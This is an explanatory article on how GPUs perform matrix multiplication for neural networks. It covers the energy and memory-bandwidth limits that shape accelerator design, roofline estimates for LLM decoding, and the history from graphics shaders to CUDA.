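# Why GPUs came to dominate parallel and machine-learning computation, and what could follow them

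## What a GPU does when it multiplies matrices

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a programmable processor with thousands of simple arithmetic units, which let it finish many similar tasks per second. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every computer, has a few complex cores and finishes single tasks quickly. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes for video games. GPUs now train and run most large neural networks and do much of the numerical work in the sciences. Any chip that takes heavy numerical work off the CPU is called an accelerator, and Google, Amazon and others make custom accelerators for neural networks alone. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) still treats the GPU as the default choice for both training and running large language models. Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural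 network is matrix multiplication.

### From a layer to a matrix product

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To compute each output number, a layer multiplies every input number by a stored weight and adds up the products. It then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. If the weights are arranged in a table with one row per output, and several input lists form the columns of a second table, the layer's main computation is multiplying the two tables, or matrices.

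Let the weights A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let the inputs B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each output combines one row of A with one column of B:

- top left: 1×5 + 2×7 = 19
- top right: 1×6 + 2×8 = 22
- bottom left: 3×5 + 4×7 = 43
- bottom right: 3×6 + 4×8 = 50

A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition to a running sum. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices gives four outputs, each of which takes two multiply-adds, for a total of eight. Two n-by-n matrices give n² outputs at n multiply-adds each, or n³ in total, which is 68.7 billion for n = 4,096. The usual measure of speed, floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), counts a multiply-add as two operations. Doubling n requires eight times as much arithmetic but only four times as many numbers to fetch.

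Language models use a kind of network called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of h numbers. A transformer layer has two parts. In the first, attention, every token gets a query, a key and a value. The layer scores each query against each key, a function named softmax turns the scores into fractions that add up to one, and those fractions set how much of each value goes into the result. The second part, the feed-forward network, treats each token separately. For b texts of s tokens each, and with attention split into a parallel "heads", the products are those that *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) lists:

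| Step | Matrices | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Make queries, keys and values | (bs × h) by (h × 3h) | 6bsh² |
| Score queries against keys | (s × h/a) by (h/a × s), ab times | 2bs²h |
| Average the values | (s × s) by (s × h/a), ab times | 2bs²h |
| Combine the heads | (bs × h) by (h × h) | 2bsh² |
| Feed-forward part | (bs × h) by (h × 4h), then (bs × 4h) by (4h × h) | 16bsh² |

A text of 2,048 tokens with h = 4,096 therefore needs about 893 billion operations per layer, and models have dozens of layers. The operations left out of the table add very little to the total. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) counted the operations in a layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, in *Data Movement Is All You Need* and found that matrix products made up 99.8 percent.

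### Where the chip area goes

The outputs in the small example can be calculated in any order. The 50 in the bottom corner does not depend on the 19 at the top, so four people could each calculate one output at the same time. In a large product, millions of outputs are independent in this way.

Most software is different, because the next step often depends on the last, so CPU designers use much of the chip to keep a single sequence of instructions moving. Large caches hold recent data close to the core, a branch predictor guesses which way an "if" will go, and other circuits reorder instructions so that one slow step does not block the rest. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), who worked at Intel, explain that the size and complexity of each core limit how many fit on a chip. They compared Intel's Core i7-960, which had four cores at 3.2 GHz and 8 MB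 of shared cache, with NVIDIA's GTX280 GPU, which had 30 far simpler processors at 1.3 GHz, each with eight arithmetic units and 16 KB of local memory.

Graphics could tolerate that trade because it doesn't matter when a particular pixel is finished, as long as the whole frame is on time. GPUs still make the same trade. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its programming guide, a CPU runs a few tens of threads (separate sequences of instructions) at once, while a GPU runs thousands and uses more of its transistors for arithmetic and fewer for caches and control.

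### One product, step by step

To compute the 4,096 by 4,096 product with 16-bit numbers, a program on the CPU launches a kernel, a small program that the GPU runs in many threads at once, often millions. The threads are grouped into blocks, and each block computes one rectangular tile of the output. An NVIDIA tutorial on matrix multiplication uses 128 by 256 tiles, which would divide this product among 512 blocks. Each block loads a 128 by 64 piece of A and a 64 by 256 piece of B, multiplies them, adds the result to a running total, and moves to the next pair. Its tile is complete after 64 rounds.

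Each block runs entirely on one streaming multiprocessor, the GPU's nearest equivalent to a CPU core. The H100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU of 2022, has 132 of them, and NVIDIA lists 224 for Rubin, its 2026 design. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, forbids almost all dependence between blocks, as NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains. The hardware can therefore run blocks in any order, and the same program can run on a small chip or a large one.

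Inside a block, the threads run in groups of 32, which NVIDIA calls warps. All 32 execute the same instruction together, each on its own data, so the chip fetches each instruction only once for the whole group. If a program branches and half the threads in a warp take one path, the other half sit idle until that path is done. Matrix code has almost no such branches, so all 32 threads stay active.

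Memory is the other source of idleness, because data from outside the chip take many clock cycles to arrive. A CPU relies on its caches to hide the delay, while a GPU's scheduler switches from a warp that is waiting for data to one that is ready to run. On recent chips, each multiprocessor holds up to 64 warps for this purpose, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, but that number can fall sharply when threads use many registers, the small stores that hold each thread's current numbers. A multiprocessor has 65,536 registers, which gives each thread 32 when all 64 warps are present. If every thread uses the maximum of 256, only eight warps fit, and the scheduler has fewer to switch between.

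The multiplication now happens in tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices and add a third in one instruction. Systolic arrays in Google's chips, grids of multiply-add units that pass data to their neighbours, serve the same purpose. According to MLC's *GPU Execution Model*, a programming guide to Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, tensor cores often do arithmetic ten or more times faster than the ordinary units, which handle addresses, loops and other minor tasks. Most of the programmer's work is then keeping the tensor cores supplied with data. A good kernel overlaps its stages, so that while the tensor cores work on one tile, a separate copying engine brings in the next and other threads write out the previous one. If the stages ran strictly in turn, each piece of hardware would be idle while the others worked.

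### Memory levels and number formats

Data reach the tensor cores through several levels of memory. The farther a level lies from the arithmetic units, the slower it is, and the two levels that the whole chip shares are far larger than those inside one multiprocessor. These are the sizes for the H100, from the programmer's log *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*:

| Level | Shared by | Size |
|---|---|---|
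| Registers | one multiprocessor, divided among its threads | 256 KB |
| Shared memory and L1 cache | one multiprocessor | 256 KB |
| L2 cache | the whole chip | 50 MB |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | the whole chip | 80 GB |

The first three levels are SRAM, which is fast but bulky memory on the processor chip. HBM consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor, and on the H100 it delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. The SRAM totals roughly 120 MB across all 132 multiprocessors, and the HBM holds more than 600 times as much. In our example, each 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes up 34 MB in a 16-bit format, so A, B and the result do not fit in the L2 cache together, and the order in which the GPU computes the tiles begins to matter. In NVIDIA's tutorial, which cuts each matrix into a four-by-four grid of tiles, computing four output tiles along a row requires reading 20 input tiles, while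 computing a two-by-two square requires reading 16.

On the B200, a Blackwell GPU, the L2 cache has only two to three times the bandwidth of HBM. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200* reports 21 terabytes per second for the L2 cache, falling to 16.8 when data cross between the GPU's two halves, compared with 8 for HBM. Fetching data from memory farther from the arithmetic units also takes more energy, and fetching a number from HBM takes far more than multiplying it.

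How many numbers fit at each level depends on how many bits each one uses. Floating-point formats divide their bits between an exponent, which sets the range, and a fraction, which sets the precision. FP64 uses 64 bits, which physical simulation often needs, and FP32 uses 32. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but BF16 keeps the eight-bit exponent of FP32, so it has a wider range than FP16 and less precision. FP8 uses eight bits and FP4 uses four, which can distinguish only 16 values. INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 together with a scale factor. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 GB in FP16, too much for one H100, and 35 GB in FP4.

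Numbers with fewer bits also need smaller multipliers, and a chip's advertised speed rises as the format shrinks. NVIDIA's figure of 50 petaflops (50 quadrillion operations per second) for Rubin is a peak speed in the company's own four-bit format. Vendors' advertised speeds often also assume that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. Patel and Singh halve Blackwell's four-bit (FP4) figure for ordinary dense matrices.

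### Training, prefill and decode

Training adjusts a network's weights, and inference uses the finished weights to produce answers. A training step runs a batch of examples forward through the layers, measures the error, then works backward to find how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, since it needs one set of products for each layer's inputs and another for its weights. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts the work of a step as equal to four forward passes, because the software also repeats the forward pass to save memory. Nearly all of this work is large matrix products, in which each number fetched from memory is used in many multiply-adds.

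Inference with a language model has two phases that use the GPU very differently. In prefill, the GPU reads the whole prompt at once, so if the prompt has 4,096 tokens, each weight is used in 4,096 multiply-adds. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token needs a pass through all the weights. For a single user, the GPU loads a weight from HBM, uses it in one multiply-add, and doesn't need it again until the next token. The tensor cores spend most of decode waiting for memory, and NVIDIA describes the phase as limited by the memory system.

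The usual remedy is to raise the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together, so that with 32 users each weight fetched is used in 32 multiply-adds. This helps only in part, because the GPU must also reread a separate key-value cache for each user at every step. The cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Patel and Singh calculate that for LLaMA-3 8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta, this cache takes 537 MB at 4,096 tokens and would take 17.2 GB at 131,000, slightly more than the weights themselves take.

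Batching also raises throughput, the amount of work finished per second, but increases latency, the time one request takes. Suppose a GPU needs 20 milliseconds to produce a token for one user and 40 milliseconds to produce one each for 32 users. Serving the 32 users together raises throughput from 50 tokens per second to 800 but doubles each user's wait. In real services, requests also wait for a batch to form, a delay that *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) singles out as a weak point of GPUs.

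### What else fits, and Amdahl's law

Many other computations also split into independent calculations. A blur or sharpening filter computes each new pixel from multiply-adds over its neighbours, independently of every other new pixel. In the lattice Boltzmann method for simulating fluids, each cell's next state depends only on the previous state of that cell and its neighbours, so a computer can update the cells in any order. The method reuses little data, though, and Lee and colleagues found that it is limited by memory bandwidth, much as decode is.

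Two of the 14 test programs ran slower on the GPU than on the CPU. Sorting, which moves data in irregular patterns, took 1.25 times as long. A solver for colliding objects in game physics took 1.9 times as long, because it repeatedly did a little work and then made all threads wait for one another. These figures apply to chips of that time, and the GTX280 was particularly bad at synchronising threads. Purely sequential code is a more lasting problem for GPUs, because each step needs the result of the one before, so the GPU can run only one thread, which it does slowly.

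Most programs mix both kinds of work, and Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup when only part of a program gets faster. If a fraction p of the running time becomes f times faster, the whole program becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/f) times faster. However large f is, the program can't become more than 1/(1 − p) times faster. Ivanov and colleagues timed BERT training on NVIDIA's V100 GPUs and found that matrix products made up 99.8 percent of the arithmetic but took only 61 percent of the time. Even infinitely fast tensor cores would therefore have made that training only about 2.6 times faster. The other 39 percent of the time went to softmax, normalisation and simple number-by-number steps, which do little arithmetic but move a lot of data. By merging such steps and rearranging the data, the team made BERT training 1.19 times faster overall on the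 same hardware.

The imbalance persists on newer chips. *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) reports that softmax took 22 percent of the time but made up 0.56 percent of the operations when GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, ran on an H100 with texts of 8,192 tokens. That test ran the steps of attention separately, and the merged kernels in common use reduce softmax's share of the time considerably. But softmax needs exponentials, and an H100 multiprocessor can start 16 of those per clock cycle, compared with 4,096 multiply-adds. NVIDIA has quadrupled the rate for exponentials in 16-bit formats from Blackwell to Rubin.

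## What energy and bandwidth calculations predict

The energy each operation takes and the rate at which memory delivers data limit how fast a chip can multiply matrices. Both figures appear in data sheets and published circuit measurements, so an engineer can calculate the maximum speed before running any program.

### How power became the limit

For about three decades, smaller transistors made chips faster without making them hotter. The rule behind this is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, the IBM engineer who set it out in 1974. The energy a transistor uses to switch is proportional to CV², where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes on per volt) and V is the supply voltage. The power it draws is that energy times the clock frequency. Suppose a new generation shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its old size. C falls to 0.7 of its old value, designers lower V by the same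 factor, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. The transistor also takes up half the area, so each square millimetre holds twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, and gives off the same heat as before.

Dennard scaling failed because voltage stopped falling. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), designers had trouble going below one volt, and the insulating layer under each transistor's gate leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. CPU clock speeds stopped rising in 2007. *Dennard scaling*, a set of supercomputing course notes, dates the breakdown to around 2006 and describes Intel's hot-running Prescott Pentium 4 of 2004 as an early sign. If voltage stays constant, the same shrink multiplies each transistor's power by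 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor then uses the same power in half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubles. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises 1.4 times.

In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz wrote that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and he expected specialised chips to be the solution. Power equals operations per second times joules per operation (*Hardware Specialization*, Stanford course slides, 2025). Once a chip reaches its power limit, which NVIDIA rates at 700 watts for the H100, it can do more operations per second only if each one uses less energy.

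Running circuits slowly is one way to do that, because a slower circuit can work at a lower voltage and energy falls with the square of the voltage. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, by NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally (2023), describes a neural-network test chip that runs at 152 MHz to 1,760 MHz, on 0.46 to 1.05 volts. At its lowest speed, the chip is 11.6 times slower than at its highest, but its switching energy per operation is about 5.2 times lower. Twelve slow copies would therefore match one fast chip on roughly a fifth of the energy, or somewhat more once leakage is counted, and would fit in under two square millimetres. This requires work that can be split into twelve independent parts, as matrix multiplication can.

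### What each operation costs

The other way to save energy is to reduce the work that isn't arithmetic. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), John Hennessy of Stanford lists the following energy figures from Horowitz. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
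| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Reading a register | 6 |
| Reading the L1 cache | 10 |
| Reading the L2 cache | 20 |
| Controlling one instruction | 20–40 |
| Reading the L3 cache | 100 |
| Reading off-chip memory | 1,300–2,600 |

Dally's version of the table is for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations behind current chips, so the ratios matter more than the absolute values. Control uses 18 to 36 times as much energy as the 16-bit multiplication it directs, and an off-chip memory access uses more than a thousand times as much as the multiplication.

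A processor that issues one instruction per multiplication spends most of its energy on things other than the multiplication itself. In an embedded processor described in a 2023 MIT lecture, arithmetic used 6 percent of the energy, supplying instructions 42 percent, supplying data 28 percent, and clock and control circuits 24 percent.

Number formats also affect energy use. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its energy grows roughly with the square of the width in bits. In Dally's table, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 pJ and an 8-bit one uses 0.2 pJ. The ratio is 15.5, close to the 16 expected from the square rule.

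### One instruction for 64 multiply-adds

Tensor cores reduce the control energy per operation by doing more arithmetic with each instruction. Dally (2026) estimates in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that fetching and decoding a GPU instruction and fetching its operands takes about 30 pJ, again scaled to 45 nanometres. A 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5 pJ. The first tensor-core instruction, which NVIDIA introduced with the V100 in 2017, works on 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers. It performs 64 multiply-adds, using 110 pJ for arithmetic and the same 30 pJ for overhead.

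| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per multiply-add (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Four-element dot product | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9.0 |
| 4-by-4 matrix multiply-add | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 |

The matrix instruction cuts the energy of a multiply-add about 14 times, and nearly all of the saving comes from overhead.

Dally's own percentages don't quite match these figures. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) puts the overhead at 2,000 percent for the single multiply-add, 500 percent for the dot product and 22 percent for the matrix instruction. The first two are overhead divided by arithmetic. Calculated the same way, the third should be 30/110, or 27 percent, which is the figure in Stanford's *Hardware Acceleration of DNNs* (2024), taken from a 2018 talk by Dally. The 22 percent looks like overhead as a share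 of the total, 30/140. The discrepancy is harmless, but these are round estimates for teaching, and they come from a vendor.

The CPU's disadvantage is harder to quantify. In the 2026 lecture Dally put its instruction overhead at 100 times the GPU's, which would be 3,000 pJ. The 2023 slides give 250 pJ for an instruction on an ARM A-15, a phone-class core made at 28 nanometres, and Hennessy's table gives 20 to 40 pJ for control alone. These figures cover different things at different process sizes. All three also describe one operation per instruction, whereas CPUs have long had vector instructions that spread the overhead over several numbers, much as a GPU spreads it over a warp. A more cautious rule of thumb, from the 2025 Stanford slides, is that GPU cores do about 10 times as much work per watt as a CPU running good C code, provided the work is parallel and arithmetic is the bottleneck.

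According to the same slides, fixed-function chips are 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as CPUs, but only for work that avoids floating-point arithmetic. For matrix multiplication, custom accelerators have only a limited advantage over GPUs, because the tensor core already provides the largest saving. Dally estimates that instruction overhead takes about 11 percent of the energy in the GPUs NVIDIA ships today, so a rival that eliminated instructions entirely would save only about a tenth. In an older comparison by Dally, a dedicated matrix unit in Xavier, NVIDIA's chip for cars, was only about twice as efficient as the V100's matrix instruction, and part of that gain came from switching off multipliers when an input was zero.

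In a neural-network accelerator that NVIDIA built for research, arithmetic took 47 percent of the energy, and moving numbers between buffers took almost all the rest. A successor to the GPU would have to use less energy on one of the two, by multiplying more efficiently or by moving data shorter distances to and from memory.

### The roofline

Memory also limits speed directly, since arithmetic units can't work on numbers that haven't arrived. Computer architects estimate the effect with the roofline model. Operations per byte, also called arithmetic intensity, is the arithmetic a program does divided by the bytes it moves to and from memory. Then

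attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the limit on a program's speed rises in a straight line and then becomes flat. The corner is at peak speed divided by bandwidth, and a program to its left leaves arithmetic units idle. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a small CPU with a peak speed of one trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second, which puts the corner at 20 operations per byte.

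The H100 can do up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting skipped zeros, and its HBM delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. The corner of its roofline, above which arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits speed, is therefore at 591 operations per byte. In 16-bit formats, the peak halves and the corner drops to 295.

The 4,096 by 4,096 matrix product needs 2 × 4,096³ operations, or 137 billion. In an 8-bit format, the GPU reads two matrices and writes one, 50.3 million bytes in all, so it performs 2,731 operations per byte. That is well past the H100's corner, so arithmetic speed sets the limit. At peak speed the arithmetic would take 69 microseconds, while moving the data would take 15. In general, an n by n product at one byte per number has 2n/3 operations per byte, which exceeds the corner value when n is above about 890.

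This calculation optimistically assumes that each number crosses from HBM only once. If the program uses output tiles of 128 by 256 and the blocks share nothing through the L2 cache, each block fetches a 128 by 4,096 strip of one matrix and a 4,096 by 256 strip of the other, about 1.6 million bytes, for 268 million operations. At that ratio of 167 operations per byte, the same multiplication on the same chip could reach at most 28 percent of peak. Whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits the multiplication depends on how well the program reuses the data it fetches, which the data sheet doesn't show.

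### Decoding for one user, and for many

Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights stored in one byte each. Generating a token for one user takes one multiply-add per weight, or two operations per byte. The H100 can read all 70 gigabytes 48 times a second, so one user gets at most 48 tokens per second. At that rate the chip does 6.7 trillion operations per second, 0.3 percent of its peak.

Prefill of a 4,096-token prompt on the same chip lies far to the right of the corner, at about 8,200 operations per byte. At peak speed, the GPU would process the prompt in 0.29 seconds, or 14,000 tokens per second. Prompts shorter than about 295 tokens would fall to the left of the corner if the GPU processed them alone.

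Batching moves decode to the right. If weights were the only data, 295 users would be enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, but the key-value caches grow with the batch. Llama 3 70B, Meta's model of this size, stores 163,840 numbers for every token of context (1,024 for keys and 1,024 for values in each of 80 layers). At one byte per number and 4,096 tokens of context, that adds 0.67 gigabytes per user to what the GPU reads at each step. The attention arithmetic over that cache adds about 11 billion operations to the 140 billion for the weights. The roofline then gives these ceilings:

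| Users in the batch | Read per step (GB) | Operations per byte | Tokens per second per H100, all users | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 2.1 | 47 | 0.4% |
| 14 | 79 | 27 | 590 | 4.5% |
| 64 | 113 | 85 | 1,900 | 14% |
| 256 | 242 | 160 | 3,500 | 27% |
| No limit | – | 225 | 5,000 | 38% |

One H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 14 users. Larger batches need several GPUs, and the table leaves out the time those GPUs would spend exchanging data. Going from one user to 14 barely slows each user, who still gets 42 tokens per second, while total output rises more than twelvefold.

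The last row is the more important one. However many users join, the arithmetic units never exceed 38 percent of peak, because beyond a certain point each new user adds data to read in proportion to the added work. For each token of context, attention in one layer does 4h operations, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. Llama 3 70B shares each key and value among eight query heads, so the GPU reads 2h/8 numbers for those operations. If the cache uses one byte per number, that is 16 operations per byte, regardless of batch size.

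*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) derives this limit in general form. Storing the cache at two bits per number raises the limit to 64 operations per byte, but the H100's corner for 16-bit arithmetic is still 4.6 times higher. Long contexts push the whole calculation towards the cache's limit. With 131,072 tokens per user, no batch gets above about 23 operations per byte, which allows 4 percent of the 8-bit peak.

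The roofline also relates response speed to memory bandwidth. In the 2026 lecture, Dally said that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs reach around 250 tokens per second per user and that the company hopes for 2,500 to 5,000. Serving one user at 2,500 tokens per second with the 70-gigabyte model would require reading 175 terabytes per second, the combined memory bandwidth of 52 H100s. Mixture-of-experts models need much less bandwidth than other models of the same size because they use only some of their weights for each token.

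A GPU is still a better choice than a CPU for decode because its memory has more bandwidth. Its thousands of multipliers contribute little to this advantage. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a bandwidth of 51 gigabytes per second for an ordinary DDR5 memory module. A server with twelve of these modules would have about 610 gigabytes per second, less than a fifth of the H100's bandwidth.

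### The energy of fetching

Operations per byte also determines how energy is split between arithmetic and memory access. Ma and Patterson give rough figures for current memory. A stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, draws about 40 watts while delivering 1,638 gigabytes per second, and a DDR5 module draws 12 watts while delivering 51. HBM4 therefore uses about 24 pJ per byte and DDR5 about 235. Reading eight bytes takes about 1,900 pJ from DDR5, which is within Hennessy's old range of 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, but only about 195 pJ from HBM4. For a modern GPU, the table therefore overstates the energy of a memory read by a factor of roughly 7 to 13.

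Arithmetic now takes less energy too. Dividing the H100's 700 watts by its peak 8-bit speed gives 0.35 pJ per operation, including caches, control and everything else. (Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* uses the same calculation for 16-bit numbers, which gives about 1.4 trillion operations per joule.) At HBM4's energy per byte, the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix product would use about 2.5 percent as much energy on HBM as on arithmetic. Decoding for one user would use about 35 times as much on HBM as on arithmetic. A more efficient multiplier would therefore greatly reduce the energy used by the matrix product but barely change the energy used to decode for one user.

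### Rival chips on paper

The same division works for any accelerator. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected the ratings below in *The xPU-athalon*, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Cerebras and Groq make accelerators that keep a model's weights in SRAM instead of HBM.

| Accelerator | Peak (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory for weights (GB) | Operations per byte to stay busy | Chips to hold 70 GB |
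|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 80 | 591 | 1 |
| AMD MI300 | 2,614 | 5.3 | 192 | 493 | 1 |
| Google TPUv5e | 197 | 0.82 | 16 | 241 | 5 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 125,000 | 21,000 | 44 | 6 | 2 |
| Groq | 188 | 80 | 0.23 | 2.4 | 305 |

The ratings use different number formats, which can change a ratio severalfold, but the gap between the HBM chips and the SRAM chips is closer to a hundredfold. Decode for a single user takes two operations per byte, so it could in principle use most of a Groq chip's arithmetic and about a third of a Cerebras wafer's. By this measure, both suit decode far better than any GPU does.

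The last column shows the problem. If 305 Groq chips work in sequence, each on its own slice of the model, reading all the weights takes 0.88 milliseconds and one user gets at most about 1,100 tokens per second. If all of them work on every layer at once, the ceiling rises to 350,000, but the chips could not approach it because they would spend nearly all their time passing messages. Golden and colleagues modelled this for Llama 3.1 70B. Groq's chips were among the best choices for decode in speed and energy per token when the calculation left out communication between chips, but not once it included the time to exchange data.

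### Delivered speed, cost and adoption

Every figure so far is an upper limit, and real programs fall short of it by amounts the formula can't predict. Dally reports that software alone improved NVIDIA's results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, 2.5 to 3 times in the H100's first six months, while the hardware and its roofline stayed the same. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) proposes measuring this gap for decode by dividing the time the memory would need at its rated bandwidth by the median time of 30 measured steps. A result of 1 would mean that the roofline had predicted the speed exactly.

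Energy estimates are further off. During single-user decode, the calculation above gives the H100 about 82 watts for HBM and 2 for arithmetic. Golden and colleagues found that it draws 350 to 420 watts, or 50 to 60 percent of its rated power, while decoding a smaller Llama model, and about 140 watts when idle. Some of the difference comes from the H100's older memory, and much of the rest is power the chip uses whether or not it is computing, which adding up operations leaves out.

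Energy per operation explains why chips are designed as they are, but it is much less useful for predicting which chip is cheapest to own, because that depends on the price of the chip, its memory and the building that houses it. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running an H100 at full power for a year costs about $610, and Epoch AI describes energy as only a small part of the cost of computation.

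The arithmetic is not specific to GPUs either. The case from Dennard scaling and instruction overhead applies to any chip with many simple units and little control circuitry, and custom accelerators fit that description better. In Hennessy's breakdown of chip area, control takes up 30 percent of a core in Intel's Skylake CPU and 2 percent of Google's second TPU. In 2014, when a GPU still had the overhead of an instruction for every multiply-add, an engineer comparing designs could reasonably have predicted that specialised chips would replace GPUs for neural networks. That prediction would have assumed a fixed GPU design, but NVIDIA added the dot-product instruction around 2015 and the matrix instruction in 2017. The 2024 Stanford slides summarise this approach as "evolve, don't replace".

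## The historical record from graphics cards to neural networks

Energy and bandwidth calculations favour any chip with many simple arithmetic units, and a graphics card is only one such chip. This section traces what engineers built, in order, and what they wrote about it at the time, to help explain why researchers ended up using graphics cards.

### From fixed pipelines to shaders

In 1968 David Evans and Ivan Sutherland founded a company to build 3-D graphics machines, which filled several racks and went to customers such as makers of flight simulators. By the late 1980s Silicon Graphics had fit the equipment into a workstation. 3-D games consoles then created a mass market. In *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, Dally, Keckler and Kirk count more than 60 startups that sold graphics accelerators for PCs. One was NVIDIA, founded in 1993, which came to dominate the market.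 The article is an insider account, since Dally and Keckler worked at NVIDIA when they wrote it in 2021 and Kirk had been its chief scientist.

A 3-D scene is a list of triangles, and a computer draws it in two stages. The vertex stage calculates where each triangle's corners land on the screen and how the light falls on them. The pixel stage, also called the fragment stage, works out the colour of every pixel the triangle covers. The first 3-D cards for PCs did only the pixel stage and left the vertex stage to the CPU. NVIDIA's GeForce 256, released in 1999, did both, and NVIDIA called it a "graphics processing unit". Calculating a corner's position means multiplying a 4-by-4 matrix by a vector, so GPUs did small matrix products from the start. The circuits were fixed, though, so programmers could choose among settings but not change the calculation.

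Game developers wanted effects that the chip designers had not foreseen, so the designers added shaders, small programs that the GPU runs for each corner (vertex) or pixel. Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues (2008), of NVIDIA, date the first vertex shaders on a chip to the GeForce 3 in 2001. Programmable pixel processors came in 2002 with the Radeon 9700 from NVIDIA's rival ATI, and they calculated with 24-bit floating-point numbers. NVIDIA followed with 32-bit floating point in the GeForce FX. The earlier GeForce 256 had used integers for its pixels, which work well for colours but poorly for physics. Floating-point pixel shaders let a gaming card do arithmetic that was useful to scientists.

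### Arithmetic disguised as drawing

GPUs were attractive for their speed. A chip from NVIDIA's 2004 GeForce 6 line had a peak of 108 billion 32-bit operations per second, against 8 billion for a CPU of the time. But the GeForce chip accepted only drawing commands, which made it hard to use for other computation.

To add two lists of numbers, a programmer stored each list as a texture, an image that a game would normally wrap around an object. The program then told the GPU to draw a rectangle with one pixel for each entry in the answer. For each pixel, a shader read one number from each texture, added them and wrote the sum as the pixel's "colour". The CPU could then read the finished picture back as a list of numbers. Each run of the shader could write only to its own pixel, so programmers had to rearrange any algorithm that wrote results elsewhere.

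Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan (2004), in *Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication*, found that even near-optimal GPU versions of matrix multiplication were less efficient than good CPU code, although the task had seemed ideal for GPUs. The GPU had plenty of arithmetic units, but its caches could not supply data fast enough to keep them busy.

At Stanford, the graduate student Ian Buck was trying to let programmers use GPUs without presenting their computations as drawing. In the abstract of a 2003 talk, he wrote that GPUs would become a powerful computing resource only with the right abstraction of the hardware. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that added two main ideas to the C language, streams and kernels. A stream is a collection of similar items, and a kernel is a function that the chip applies to each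 item, in any order. Brook's compiler turned kernels into shaders, and its supporting software stored streams as textures and issued the drawing commands, so programmers didn't have to handle graphics operations themselves. On five test applications, including a matrix-vector product and ray tracing, Brook programs ran about as fast as hand-written GPU code and up to seven times faster than CPU versions.

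*CGIS, a new Language for Data-Parallel GPU Programming* (2004) proposed a competitor to Brook and argued that scientists needed a single language that would keep working as the hardware changed.

### One processor for everything, and CUDA

Brook was originally the language for Merrimac, a design for a dedicated stream processor from Dally's group at Stanford. Dally started consulting for NVIDIA in 2003 to bring ideas from that work into its next major chip, and Buck joined the company in 2004 to develop what became CUDA.

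The G80 chip came out in November 2006. Older GPUs had separate processors for corners and pixels, so one kind sat idle when a scene mostly needed the other. The G80 used one kind, the streaming multiprocessor, for both. Microsoft's Xbox 360 had already used a unified GPU in 2005. The G80's processors could also run non-graphics programs, and threads in the same block could exchange data through shared memory. The chip had 681 million transistors, a peak of 346 billion 32-bit operations per second and 86 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. NVIDIA announced CUDA with the chip and released the software in 2007. AMD, which had bought ATI, adopted Brook for its own unified GPUs.

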